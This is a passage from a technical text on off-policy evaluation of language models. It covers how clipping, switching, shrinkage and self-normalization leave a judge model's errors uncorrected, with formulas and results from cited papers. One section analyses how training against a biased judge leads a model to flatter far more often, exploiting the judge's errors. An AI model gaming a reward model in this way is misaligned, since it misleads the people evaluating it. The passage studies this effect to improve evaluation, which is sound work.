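Suppose half of each model's responses have 100 tokens and half have 1,000, and the judge overrates only the long ones, by 0.1. The judge-only estimate is then 0.05 too high, and clipping at 10 leaves 0.035 of that error. If the judge had overrated only the short ones, clipping would have left 0.0005. If the new model also writes long answers twice as often as the old one, their weights double. A cap of 10 then has the same effect on long answers as a cap of 5 would have had on the original weights, and the uncorrected share of the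 judge's error on them rises from 70% to 77%.

### When the new model has learned the judge's mistakes

The remaining bias depends on where the judge errs as well as on how much, and the following form separates the two:

$$\text{bias}=U\cdot\mathbb E_\pi[b]\;+\;\operatorname{Cov}_\pi\!\Bigl(\Bigl(1-\frac cw\Bigr)_{+},\,b\Bigr)$$

The first term is the bias that would remain if the judge's error were unrelated to the weights. The covariance is positive when the judge is more generous to responses with large weights. In the running example, the first term is 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024 and the covariance is 0.056, so most of the bias comes from the judge's larger errors on responses with capped weights.

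Training can create exactly this overlap. Developers often train a model to raise a reward model's score g while penalizing its KL divergence from the starting model, with a coefficient β that sets the strength of the penalty. Xu and colleagues restate a known result about the ideal outcome of such training. If the starting model wrote the log, the result is that

$$\log w(x,y)=\frac{g(x,y)+C(x)}{\beta}$$

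where C depends only on the prompt. The log weight rises in a straight line with the reward model's score, and that score includes its errors. Take two responses to the same prompt that are equally good, of which the reward model overrates one by b. The overrated response has a weight exp(b/β) times as large as the other's. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their own runs of this kind, and at that setting an error of 0.2 on the reward model's scale multiplies the weight by 55.

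In the running example, suppose flattering and plain responses are equally good and the developer trains the old model against the judge with β = 0.107. The ideal trained model would flatter in 30% of its responses, up from 1%. An evaluator who then uses the same judge, or one with the same biases, will find the largest weights on the responses that the judge overrates most. Real training only approximates this ideal and can also fail in cruder ways. Xu and colleagues found that when their reward model was overconfident, the trained model tended to collapse into repeating high-scoring tokens.

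Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) derived an estimate of this kind for language-model text and proved that it is doubly robust. Their paper, *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, also reports figures that show how much a correction can matter. In one experiment, people read texts about the Hong Kong protests and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly the United States should support Hong Kong. The judge was a simple regression on word categories.

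Of four models, the one trained to maximize the regression's predictions had the highest judge-only score, 25.0. The correction lowered that score by 2.8 points, making it the lowest of the four. The corrections for the other three ranged from −0.3 to +1.3. Lin and colleagues stabilized the weights numerically and gave no error margins for these scores, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but they concluded that this model performed worse than one only fine-tuned on the texts.

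### What remains of double robustness

A doubly robust estimate is normally right if either the weights or the judge is right, but clipping makes the weights wrong by design, leaving only the judge. If the judge's error b is zero everywhere, the bias is zero at any threshold. If the judge is wrong, perfect likelihoods correct its errors only where the weights are below c. With a fixed threshold, the estimate therefore converges to the true value only if the judge's errors average out over the capped responses. Raising c as labels accumulate could restore the guarantee in theory, but at 1,000 tokens even c = 1,000 leaves 19% of the target policy's probability uncorrected.

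*Doubly Robust Estimators with Weak Overlap* (Ma, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2023) shows the loss in a simulation from economics. The simulation compared treated and untreated groups before and after a treatment that had no effect, with 10,000 observations in each of 10,000 repetitions. The estimator discarded observations whose estimated probability of treatment was extreme.

When the outcome model was right but the treatment probabilities were wrong, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. When the probabilities were right but the outcome model was wrong, coverage fell to 71% at a trimming threshold of 0.05 and to 34% at 0.10. These intervals reflect sampling noise but not bias, so when the estimate is biased, a larger sample narrows them around the wrong value.

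Ma and colleagues restored coverage to 94–95% with a polynomial that estimates what the discarded observations would have contributed. This extrapolation is plausible when the discarded part is small, but for long responses the discarded part may be most of the target policy.

*Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (2026) points out that double robustness is a large-sample property that may fail in finite samples, and that adding an outcome model does nothing about extreme weights. With 1,000 labelled responses of 1,000 tokens each, an evaluator gives up little by clipping, because the unclipped guarantee was already weak. The stronger objection is that clipping makes the estimate look trustworthy. When one weight dominates, the low ESS of an unclipped estimate at least reveals the problem. Clipping raises the ESS without adding any information about the responses the old model rarely wrote.

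The same paper recommends restricting the question to cases with enough overlap. For example, a medical researcher might reasonably report a treatment's effect only on the kinds of patients who sometimes receive it and sometimes do not. Ma and colleagues object that this restriction replaces the quantity of interest with a more convenient one. Their objection is especially strong for language models, because a developer wants to know how good the new model's responses are, including those the old model would hardly ever have written.

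### A test on language-model preferences

Xu and colleagues provide a direct test with language models. Their estimator measures how often people would prefer a response from the target policy to one from the logging policy. Each record contains a prompt x, two responses from the logging policy, and a label z that is 1 if the annotator preferred the first response and 0 otherwise. The judge g is a preference model that predicts the probability of that choice. In the present notation, each record contributes

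$$\tfrac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[g(x,y,y^{(a)})\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl(w^{(1)}-w^{(2)}\bigr)\bigl(z-g(x,y^{(1)},y^{(2)})\bigr)$$

The first part is the judge-only estimate, which compares fresh responses with each of the two logged ones. The second part is the correction term, which contains the difference between two weights because a vote for one response is also a vote against the other.

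Their main theorem gives this estimator's mean squared error as the smallest error any regular estimator could achieve, plus two terms that shrink as data accumulate, plus a bias term. The bias term is on the order of the squared error in the logging probabilities times the squared error of the preference model. If either the logging probabilities or the preference model is exactly right, the mean squared error goes to zero with enough data.

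The theorem assumes coverage, meaning that no weight exceeds some constant. Such a constant usually exists for responses of limited length, but it can be very large, and the proof multiplies the bias term by its square. When weights are as extreme as those Landesberg and Narayan computed, no realistic log comes close to the limit that the theorem describes.

For the test, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 125 million parameters to continue film reviews from their first five words, and used it as the logging policy. They trained it further on preferences from a sentiment classifier to produce the target policy, which had a true preference rate of 0.681. They ran the estimator with each combination of right and wrong components. The wrong preference model gave random numbers between 0 and 1, and the wrong logging probabilities came from the model before fine-tuning.

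Averaged over 500 simulations, the error was close to zero with 1,500 records when both components were correct. It was substantially smaller when one component was correct than when neither was. When both were wrong, the error barely fell beyond 800 records. Xu and colleagues interpret these results as confirmation of double robustness.

But they also clipped the weights, at 100 when the logging probabilities were right and at 40 when they were wrong. The appendix states these caps for the estimate that uses weighted labels alone, but explains their size by the wish to demonstrate double robustness, so they presumably applied to the doubly robust estimate as well. The effect seems visible in the mean squared errors from a second run, with a model of 7 billion parameters:

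| Records | Both right | Only the preference model wrong | Only the logging probabilities wrong | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0022 | 0.0249 | 0.0669 | 0.2652 |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 | 0.0188 | 0.0214 | 0.0693 |
| 2,000 | 0.0007 | 0.0168 | 0.0134 | 0.0433 |
| 3,000 | 0.0004 | 0.0166 | 0.0084 | 0.0460 |

The mean squared error of an unbiased estimate is inversely proportional to the number of records, so six times the data should cut it to a sixth. The error fell to an eighth when the preference model was right and the logging probabilities were wrong. When the logging probabilities were right and the preference model was wrong, it fell by only a third and levelled off near 0.0166, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.13 (its square root) in the estimated preference rate.

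Ma and colleagues found that the estimate was still accurate when the weights were bad but no longer accurate when the judge was bad, which is the pattern clipping would produce. Clipping is the most likely cause because it was the only deliberate change to the weights in that condition, though errors in the computed likelihoods could have contributed.

For training, Xu and colleagues clipped much harder, keeping every ratio between 0.04 and 2.5, a range they call "fairly casual (and wide)". Their summaries had at most 128 tokens. With s = 0.1, an upper limit of 2.5 would leave about 19% of the judge's error uncorrected at 128 tokens and over 80% at 1,000 tokens.

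### Capping each step instead of the whole sequence

The weight for a long sequence is a product, so an evaluator might cap each factor, hoping to keep the product from becoming too large. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, for a language model that recommends treatment for sepsis. Every four hours the model chooses one of 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. They evaluated it on the records of 500 intensive-care patients with 4,787 treatment decisions, or about ten per patient. Their doubly robust estimate combined a learned outcome model with weights that compared the language model's choices with the doctors' estimated behaviour.

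Pei and colleagues kept the ratio at each decision between 1/20 and 20. These limits changed 47% of the ratios, but the ESS was still 1.9 out of 500, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. A limit of 20 per decision allows a product of about three trillion over an average stay, so it gave no useful bound on the weights. Capping the whole product at 20 would have bounded every patient's weight but introduced the bias derived above. The per-decision limits raised small ratios and lowered large ones, so the direction of their bias is unknown.

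The share of capped ratios had little to do with the collapse. A small network trained to imitate the doctors had an ESS of 2.5, although the limits changed only 0.19% of its ratios. Pei and colleagues attribute the low ESS to small differences at each decision that compound over a stay. On a scale from −1 to 1, the outcome model alone gave the imitating policy a value of 0.58, and the doubly robust correction, which was based on the equivalent of two or three patients, lowered it to −0.48.

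For the language model, the doubly robust estimate was 0.881 with the limits and 0.877 without them. This agreement is only weakly reassuring because both estimates depend on the same outcome model and on very little effective data.

Capping each token's ratio would help even less with free text. Over 1,000 tokens, a cap of 1.1 per token still allows a product of about 10⁴¹. In the earlier example, where each token multiplies the weight by 1.105 or 0.905, this cap would hardly change any ratio.

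At a second hospital, Pei and colleagues instead changed the policy under evaluation. They blended the language model's choices with the local doctors' estimated behaviour until every ratio lay between 1/20 and 20 without clipping and the ESS on a validation set was adequate. This made the weights usable, but the resulting value is for the blend, not the language model's original policy.

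## Switching, smooth shrinkage and the choice of threshold

Clipping caps the weight of a response at a fixed maximum. Switching drops the correction entirely for heavily weighted responses, while smooth shrinkage reduces it more as the weight grows. All these methods rely more on the judge where they reduce the correction, so they lie between the judge-only estimate and the unmodified doubly robust one.

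### How much each estimate relies on the judge

Su, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CAB*, fit most of these methods into one family with three weighting functions, α, β and γ. In the present notation, the family is

$$\hat V=\frac1N\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,g(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)+\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\beta_i\,z_i+\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,\gamma_i\,g(x_i,y_i)$$

The first sum contains the judge's scores on fresh responses, the second contains the weighted labels, and the third contains the judge's weighted scores on logged responses. The original formula has a sum over every possible action in place of the first sum. A language model has too many possible responses to sum over, but an average over fresh ones has the same expected value.

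Their theorem gives the bias of any member of the family. When the weights w are exact, it reduces to

$$\text{bias}=\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[(\alpha+\gamma)\,b+(\alpha+\beta+\gamma-1)\,q\bigr]$$

where b is the judge error and q the true expected label. The sum α + γ is the judge's share, the fraction of its error that stays on a given response. The second term vanishes if the three functions add up to one, as they do for every method in this table:

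| Estimate | α | β | γ | Judge's share | Bias in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed blend, half and half | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0.06 |
| SWITCH, c = 10 | 1 if w > c, else 0 | 1 if w ≤ c, else 0 | 0 | 1 if w > c, else 0 | 0.12 |
| CAB, c = 10 | 1 − β | min(c/w, 1) | 0 | 1 − min(c/w, 1) | 0.08 |
| Clipped doubly robust, c = 10 | 1 | min(c/w, 1) | −β | 1 − min(c/w, 1) | 0.08 |
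| Smooth shrinkage, λ = 100 | 1 | λ/(w² + λ) | −β | w²/(w² + λ) | 0.108 |

Smooth shrinkage, a later method, fits the same formula. Each method's functions add up to one, except when clipped labels are used without a judge. In that case they add up to less than one, which is equivalent to giving the missing part a score of zero.

Su, Wang and colleagues propose continuous adaptive blending (CAB), which fills in the clipped-off part of each weight with the judge's score. Their second version, CAB-DR, is the same as the clipped doubly robust estimate. CAB and CAB-DR have the same bias when the weights are exact, but CAB is more sensitive to errors in the weights. Suppose that true quality is 0.6 throughout the running example and every computed weight is 10% too low. The weight errors on plain responses, which make up 70% of the new model's output, then lower CAB's estimate by 0.70 × 0.10 ×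 0.6 = 0.042. They don't lower the CAB-DR estimate, because it weights only the residuals and the judge is right about plain responses. Since computed sequence weights often contain large errors, CAB-DR is the safer choice for language models.

### SWITCH: the judge alone above the threshold

Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, proposed SWITCH after observing that the judge alone is sometimes much more accurate than the doubly robust estimate. This can happen even with a perfect judge, because large weights still multiply the noise in the labels. In the running example, if the judge were perfect and the labels had a random error of 0.3, the correction from 1,000 labels would still have a standard error of about 0.03.

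SWITCH uses labels for responses with weights up to a threshold, and only the judge for the rest. Its doubly robust version, SWITCH-DR, therefore discards large weights instead of capping them, which leaves the judge's entire error on the affected responses:

$$\text{bias}_{\text{SWITCH}}=\mathbb E_\pi\bigl[b\,\mathbf 1(w>c)\bigr]$$

With a threshold of 10, SWITCH-DR leaves the full bias of 0.12 in the running example. It still uses about 990 labels, but all of them are for plain responses, where the judge needs no correction. Any threshold from 0.71 up to just below 30 gives the same result, and at 30 the bias disappears.

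Su, Wang and colleagues found that SWITCH's error changed erratically with the threshold on several datasets, and they suspect these jumps are the reason. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes a similar problem with hard clipping when no judge is used. In its example, a badly chosen threshold makes every alternative look worse than a poor logging policy, so a developer who trusted the estimates would keep that policy.

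Wang and colleagues prove that when prompts rarely repeat and no dependable reward model exists, no method can improve on importance weighting or the doubly robust estimate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. SWITCH can therefore do substantially better than these two only when the judge is reasonably good. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) proves that a form of SWITCH is optimal in the worst case, up to a constant factor, for the simpler problem of choosing among fixed options with no prompt, but this version stops switching once the sample is large enough.

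Su, Wang and colleagues tested switching at Amazon Music by evaluating a recommendation policy from the logs of another policy that could choose, on average, only 33% of the available actions. They took the true value from an online experiment. At most thresholds, SWITCH and CAB were more accurate than the reward model alone or the weighted outcomes, and they were more accurate than the doubly robust estimate over a wide range of thresholds. The logs had no outcomes for actions that the old policy could not choose, so the result depended on the reward model being good enough there, and none of these methods could have corrected it if it had overrated those actions.

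### Smooth shrinkage: from two error bounds to two formulas

Su and colleagues, in their 2020 paper on shrinkage, looked for the modified weights ŵ that minimize a bound on the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. They first show that when ŵ lies between zero and w, the variance differs by at most 1/n from

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[\hat w^2(z-g)^2\bigr]$$

With residuals of at most one, their pessimistic bound limits the bias to the average of w − ŵ, as before, and the expectation above to the average of ŵ². A parameter λ sets the price of bias relative to variance, and each response contributes

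$$2\lambda(w-\hat w)+\hat w^2$$

The derivative is zero at ŵ = λ. Since ŵ cannot exceed w, the solution is the clipped weight min(w, λ).

The optimistic bound also uses the judge's accuracy. Let L be its mean squared residual on the log. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the averages of the squares, gives

$$|\text{bias}|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[(w-\hat w)^2]\;L},\qquad \mathbb E_\mu\bigl[\hat w^2(z-g)^2\bigr]\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_\mu[w^2\hat w^2]\;L}$$

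Each response now contributes λ(w − ŵ)² + w²ŵ², and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat w=\frac{\lambda w}{w^2+\lambda}$$

This modified weight rises to a maximum of √λ/2 at w = √λ, then falls towards zero. With λ = 100, a weight of 10 becomes 5, a weight of 30 becomes 3, and a weight of 10,000 becomes 0.01. The responses most characteristic of the new model therefore get the least correction. In the running example, flattering responses keep a tenth of their weight, so 90% of the judge's error remains and the estimate is 0.108 too high.

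The weight falls towards zero as w grows because of one step in the derivation. Cauchy–Schwarz gives a variance bound containing ŵ⁴, which Su and colleagues replace with the larger quantity w²ŵ², and this leads to a simple formula. Minimizing with ŵ⁴ instead gives a weight that satisfies ŵ + 2ŵ³/λ = w and keeps rising with w. For λ = 100 and w = 30, it would be 10, though λ does not mean quite the same thing in the two problems, so this value matters less than the fact that the weight keeps rising. Aiming for a low mean squared error therefore does not require the responses with the largest original weights to count least.

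A fair comparison between methods gives them the same maximum weight. Smooth shrinkage has a maximum of c when λ = 4c². It then never gives a response more weight than clipping at c does, so it leaves at least as large an uncorrected share. In the log-normal model with a spread of 0.1 per token, a maximum weight of 10 gives these uncorrected shares:

| Tokens | Clipping | Smooth shrinkage (λ = 400) | SWITCH |
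|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| 400 | 28% | 32% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 73% | 80% |
| 4,000 | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Length matters far more than the choice of method. At 1,000 tokens, replacing SWITCH with clipping recovers ten percentage points, and most of the estimate still comes from the judge.

### How evaluators choose the threshold

The usual approach is to estimate the mean squared error for each of several candidate thresholds and choose the threshold with the lowest estimate. The log provides an estimate of the variance, but the bias is harder to estimate because it depends on the judge's error on the responses that the old model rarely wrote.

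Su and colleagues use three estimates of the bias: a direct one from the logged residuals, and sample versions of the optimistic and pessimistic bounds. The method they recommend takes the smallest of the three for each candidate. The direct estimate is

$$\frac1n\sum_i(\hat w_i-w_i)(z_i-g_i)=\hat V_{\text{modified}}-\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}}$$

The estimated bias equals the difference between the modified estimate and the unmodified one on the same log. If the log lacks the responses that the correction needs, both estimates are wrong by about the same amount, so the estimated bias is close to zero. By this measure, limiting the weights in the sepsis evaluation would seem to cause almost no bias.

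Wang and colleagues estimate the bias of SWITCH more cautiously. They assume that the judge makes the largest possible error on every action above the threshold, including actions the log never recorded, and they weight each action by its probability under the new policy. An evaluator of language models could do the same without labels by sampling fresh responses from the new model, computing their importance weights from their probabilities under both models, and counting how many exceed the threshold.

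Wang and colleagues compared their rule for choosing the threshold with MAGIC, an earlier method that averages estimates from several thresholds. MAGIC tended to use the reward model alone because its estimate of the bias was too low. On ten classification datasets, their rule gave results fairly close to those of the best threshold chosen in hindsight, and SWITCH-DR was the most accurate method overall.

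A recent variant has a threshold that an exact formula gives directly. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization*, call their estimate "clipped", but they adapted it from SWITCH and it deletes corrections above the threshold. Carried over to sampled responses, their criterion is to minimize

$$\bigl(\text{share of fresh responses with }w>c\bigr)^2+\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i:\,w_i\le c}w_i^2$$

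The first term bounds the squared bias and the second bounds the variance, when scores are scaled so that the largest possible score is one. The best threshold is always either zero or equal to one of the weights, so we can find it by sorting them. Liu and colleagues wanted such a formula because they search for the best policy, and the threshold has to change with every policy they consider.

The criterion uses neither labels nor residuals, so it cannot adapt to the judge's quality. In the running example, it deletes the correction for flattering responses when there are fewer than about 200 labels, but with noiseless labels, deletion reduces the mean squared error only when there are fewer than about 100. For responses of 1,000 tokens and 1,000 labels, the best threshold under the log-normal model is near 400. This threshold leaves 38% of the new model's probability without correction,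 and the bound there allows a typical error of almost 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

In *Double Clipping*, Lichtenberg, Buchholz and colleagues (2023) raise very small weights as well as lowering large ones, to offset the downward bias of clipped labels. They say they have no mechanism for selecting the two limits. The idea has no clear counterpart in a doubly robust estimate, because residuals can have either sign and clipping therefore need not bias the estimate downward. In the running example, raising the weight of plain responses does not change the estimate, because their residuals average zero.

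### Errors that the log does not contain

A log of 100 responses from the running example has a 37% chance of containing no flattering response. Every logged weight is then 0.71, so a threshold of 10 changes none of them. All three of Su and colleagues' bias estimates are therefore exactly zero, but the true bias of clipping at 10 is 0.08. They also tested a version that adds twice the standard error to each estimate. It gives zero here too, because the values being averaged are all zero and their standard error is therefore zero.

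This affects their theoretical guarantee that the selected estimate is nearly as accurate as the best unbiased candidate, with an excess error that shrinks as n^(−3/2). The guarantee requires a bias bound that is at least as large as the true bias with high probability, but here the bound is too small in more than a third of logs. The theory also does not cover the version they recommend for practice, which uses plain sample averages.

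The problem is worse for long responses. At 4,000 tokens, most logs of 1,000 responses contain no weight above 10, so the sample version of the pessimistic bound is zero at that threshold. Estimating the uncorrected share as one minus the mean clipped weight would reveal the gap. The estimate is 0.29 for the 100-response log and nearly 1 for the log of long responses. Errors in the computed weights would distort this estimate, so it needs accurate likelihoods.

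The cautious bound of Wang and colleagues also reflects the gap. For the 100-response log, about 30% of fresh responses have a weight of 30, so the bound is 0.30 for any threshold between 0.71 and 30. But the variance estimate comes from a log with no such responses, so it does not rise with the threshold. The rule therefore selects a threshold of 30, which restores the full weights. The log has no flattering responses to apply them to, so the correction is still zero and the estimate is still 0.12 too high.

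Choosing a better threshold cannot help in such a log. *Adaptive Estimator Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy, 2020) proves that its selection method is competitive with the best candidate up to a constant factor, but the method has the same limit, because if every candidate is missing the same correction, the best one is too.

### What the benchmarks found

The strongest evidence for shrinkage comes from Su and colleagues' 2020 experiments. They turned nine classification datasets into decision problems and tested each with six logging policies and with either exact or noisy rewards. They ran each of the 108 resulting conditions 500 times, comparing shrinkage with the reward model alone, SWITCH-DR, and the ordinary and self-normalized doubly robust estimates. With exact rewards, the cautious tuning that adds two standard errors was the most accurate by a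 large margin, but it did considerably worse with noisy rewards. The simpler tuning beat the alternatives in most conditions with both exact and noisy rewards, so they recommend it.

Su and colleagues also compared clipping with smooth shrinkage, setting λ to its best value in hindsight. With each of four trained reward models, clipping was significantly better in 49 to 58 conditions and smooth shrinkage in 28 to 30. Without a reward model, clipping was significantly better in 21 conditions and smooth shrinkage in 51. This is surprising, because the optimistic bound should be tighter when the reward model is accurate. An evaluator who has a judge has some reason to prefer clipping, though they conclude that both methods should be among the candidates.

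These benchmarks have a small set of possible actions, one per class, so the same actions recur throughout the log. A second experiment, in which each action was a ranked list of five documents chosen from 20, was somewhat closer to language. Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by a factor of 1.5 or more compared with the doubly robust estimate. Choosing λ in hindsight reduced it much further, so the tuning rule missed much of the possible gain. But the logging policy chose among only 96 lists per query, and the method assumed that the reward was a sum of contributions from the individual documents, whereas most judgements of a written answer are not sums over its parts.

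Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, finds that such methods matter little when weights are moderate. The benchmark involves choosing whom to treat under a budget, with two actions and weights of at most 50. In 94.9% of 2,700 configurations, the tuned threshold for SWITCH-DR was higher than the largest weight, so SWITCH-DR gave the same estimate as the ordinary doubly robust method. Smooth shrinkage reduced the typical relative error by less than 0.001. When Li allowed larger weights, clipping improved the estimate that uses weighted outcomes alone but barely changed the doubly robust error. Neither result is strong evidence about sequence weights that span many orders of magnitude.

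Su and colleagues also used the 108 conditions to compare ways of training the judge, or reward model. They tested three ordinary regressions, having no reward model, and an existing method called MRDR ("more robust doubly robust"), which trains the reward model to minimize the variance of a doubly robust estimate with unmodified weights. MRDR was statistically as good as the best option in 65 of the 108 conditions under the unmodified estimate, but in only 18 under shrinkage. The best choice for shrinkage was a regression that weighted each training example by w², which matched the best option in 62 conditions and beat all others in 35.

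Judging by the bias formula, this is probably because shrinkage leaves the judge's errors on heavily weighted responses largely uncorrected. The judge therefore has to be most accurate on those responses, and training it with squared weights emphasizes them. With long texts, however, one or two responses would dominate the training, as they dominate the correction term.

In *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) also argue that SWITCH and shrinkage depend too heavily on their settings, and they make the reward model more cautious. Where an action is likely under the new policy but unlikely under the old one, they move the model's prediction towards a default, such as the middle of the reward scale. This may prevent the judge from giving confident but wrong scores to unfamiliar responses. But at 1,000 tokens most of the new model's responses are unfamiliar in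 this sense, and giving them all nearly the same score would reveal little about their quality.

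## Self-normalization: a full-sized correction taken from a few responses

Clipping, switching and shrinkage reduce the correction for heavily weighted responses, and some or all of the judge's error on those responses stays in the estimate. Self-normalization leaves the weights in proportion to one another and rescales them together. It divides each weight by the average weight in the log, so that the weights average exactly one. The self-normalized doubly robust estimate is

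$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SNDR}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} g(\tilde x_j,\tilde y_j)\;+\;\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(z_i-g_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

*Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments* (2025) traces self-normalization to work on importance sampling by Trotter and Tukey in 1956. The version with weighted labels and no judge is also called the Hájek estimator.

With w̄ for the average weight in the log, the ordinary correction term is

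$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\,(z_i-g_i)\;=\;\bar w\cdot\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(z_i-g_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

So the ordinary correction is the average weight, w̄, times the self-normalized correction. For long responses, w̄ is usually near zero, which makes the ordinary correction near zero too, and dividing by w̄ restores it to full size. In the rare logs where w̄ is very large, dividing by it shrinks an enormous correction.

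Self-normalization gives the residuals a total weight of one in every log, however little the old model's responses resemble the new model's. It therefore does not shift weight to the judge, as clipping does. But the correction may measure the judge's error on responses unlike those the new model would give.

### A constant error disappears

Split the judge error b into a constant k and a part d that varies between responses. With noiseless labels and many fresh responses, the error of the estimate is

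$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SNDR}}-V=\mathbb E_\pi[b]-\frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\mathbb E_\pi[d]-\frac{\sum_i w_i d_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Self-normalization cancels a constant judge error whatever the weights are. If the judge overrates every response by 0.1, the self-normalized correction is exactly −0.1, whereas the ordinary correction had only about a 2% chance of reaching half that size for 1,000 labelled responses of 4,000 tokens. Adding the same number to every judge score leaves the self-normalized estimate unchanged. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, describe the corresponding property for weighted labels without a judge.

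Any weights that add up to the right total, including equal ones, would remove a constant error. Importance weights do so inefficiently because they waste labels. If each label has a random error with standard deviation σ, these errors add noise with standard deviation σ/√ESS to the correction. In the log-normal model with a spread of 0.1 per token, 1,000 responses of 4,000 tokens each have a typical ESS of about two. With σ = 0.3, the noise is about 0.21, twice the error that the correction removes.

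Normalization also cancels some errors in the weights. If every computed weight is too high by the same factor, that factor cancels. In the running example, independent scoring errors nearly doubled the expected correction. Dividing by the average weight brings it back to −0.12 in a large log but does not restore the ESS lost to those errors. A scoring error that is the same for every token does not cancel, because it changes the weights of long responses more than those of short ones.

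Self-normalization also limits the size of the correction, because a weighted average of residuals cannot exceed the largest residual. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the self-normalized estimate therefore never exceeds twice the largest possible reward, while the ordinary doubly robust estimate has no such bound. Xiang and colleagues use the same fact to prove that if the judge's largest error shrinks to zero, the estimate converges to the truth even if the weights are badly wrong. Their proof is for their own method, but the argument applies to any nonnegative weights that add up to one.

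### An error that varies between responses

In the running example the judge errs only on flattering responses, so the constant part is not the whole problem. With 100 labels, the log contains about one flattering response on average, and the correction depends on how many it happens to contain:

| Flattering responses in the log | Chance | Ordinary correction | Self-normalized correction | Error left after self-normalization |
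|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0 | 0 | +0.12 |
| 1 | 37% | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0 |
| 2 | 18% | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| 3 | 6% | −0.36 | −0.23 | −0.11 |

With two flattering responses, the weights add up to 2 × 30 + 98 × 0.71, or about 129, and the correction is −0.4 × 60 / 129 = −0.19. Normalization shrinks the overcorrections, and the typical (root mean square) error falls from 0.119 to 0.084. The judge alone is off by 0.12, so with 100 labels the ordinary correction barely helps and the self-normalized one helps modestly.

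In the log with no flattering responses, the only warning sign is the average weight of 0.71, and normalization does nothing except hide it. Anyone who normalizes should record the average weight first.

Long responses make the problem much worse. At 4,000 tokens, the heaviest of 1,000 logged responses typically has a weight of only about one, while a typical response from the new model would have a weight of about 485 million. Yet that one logged response usually carries more than half of the total weight. The correction is then mostly the judge's error on a single response that is hardly more likely under the new model than under the old one.

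Xiang and colleagues did not test self-normalized weights, but their simulation is simple enough to show roughly how far such a correction would fall short. At a shift of τ = 4, the judge-only estimate is about 10 points too low. The residual averages 2 on logged responses and 10 on the new policy's responses, and it rises steadily in the direction of the shift. The most heavily weighted of 1,000 logged responses typically lies about 1.6 units in that direction, short of the full shift of 4. The self-normalized correction would therefore average about 5, removing half of the judge's error, while the ordinary correction removes almost none. It would also vary a great deal from log to log because it comes from one or two responses.

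### Bias in a finite log

The self-normalized estimate is biased even with perfect weights, because it divides by a random number. Let e be the residual, θ its true mean under the target policy, and L the average of w(e − θ) over the log. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, start from an exact identity for weighted labels. Applied to residuals, it reads

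$$\frac{\sum_i w_i e_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\theta+L+L\,\frac{1-\bar w}{\bar w}$$

L averages zero over many logs. The last term does not, because L and w̄ both depend on whether the log contains heavy responses. When w̄ is close to one, the last term is roughly L(1 − w̄), and its average gives the bias:

$$\text{bias}\approx-\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\mu\bigl[w^2(e-\theta)\bigr]=\frac1n\operatorname{Cov}_\pi(w,\,b)$$

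The estimate is too high when the judge's scores are most generous for the responses with the largest weights. In the running example with 100 labels, the formula gives a bias of 0.025, and an exact calculation over all possible logs gives 0.023. With 1,000 labels, the bias falls to about 0.0025, which is small compared with the reduction in standard error, from 0.038 with the ordinary correction to 0.027 with self-normalization.

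The factor 1/n makes the bias look as though it shrinks with every label. But the covariance contains the weights, and the average weight under the target policy equals the mean squared weight in the log, which is about n/ESS. So the bias is at most roughly

$$|\text{bias}|\;\lesssim\;\frac{\max\,\bigl|b-\mathbb E_\pi[b]\bigr|}{\mathrm{ESS}}$$

The relevant ESS is the one the log would have if it were large enough to represent the weights properly. For 1,000-token responses, that ESS reaches one only at about 22,000 labels, so the approximation cannot apply to smaller logs, where only the range of the judge's errors limits the bias. More labels help very slowly. For 4,000-token responses, ten times as many labels would raise an ESS of about two by less than one.

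### Clipping first, then normalizing

Evaluators can combine the two fixes by capping each weight at c and then dividing by the average capped weight. In a large log, the correction settles at the judge's average error under a particular distribution, with the sign reversed. To find that distribution, multiply the capped weight by the logging probability:

$$\mu\cdot\min(w,c)=\min(\pi,\;c\mu),\qquad \pi_c=\frac{\min(\pi,\;c\mu)}{1-U}$$

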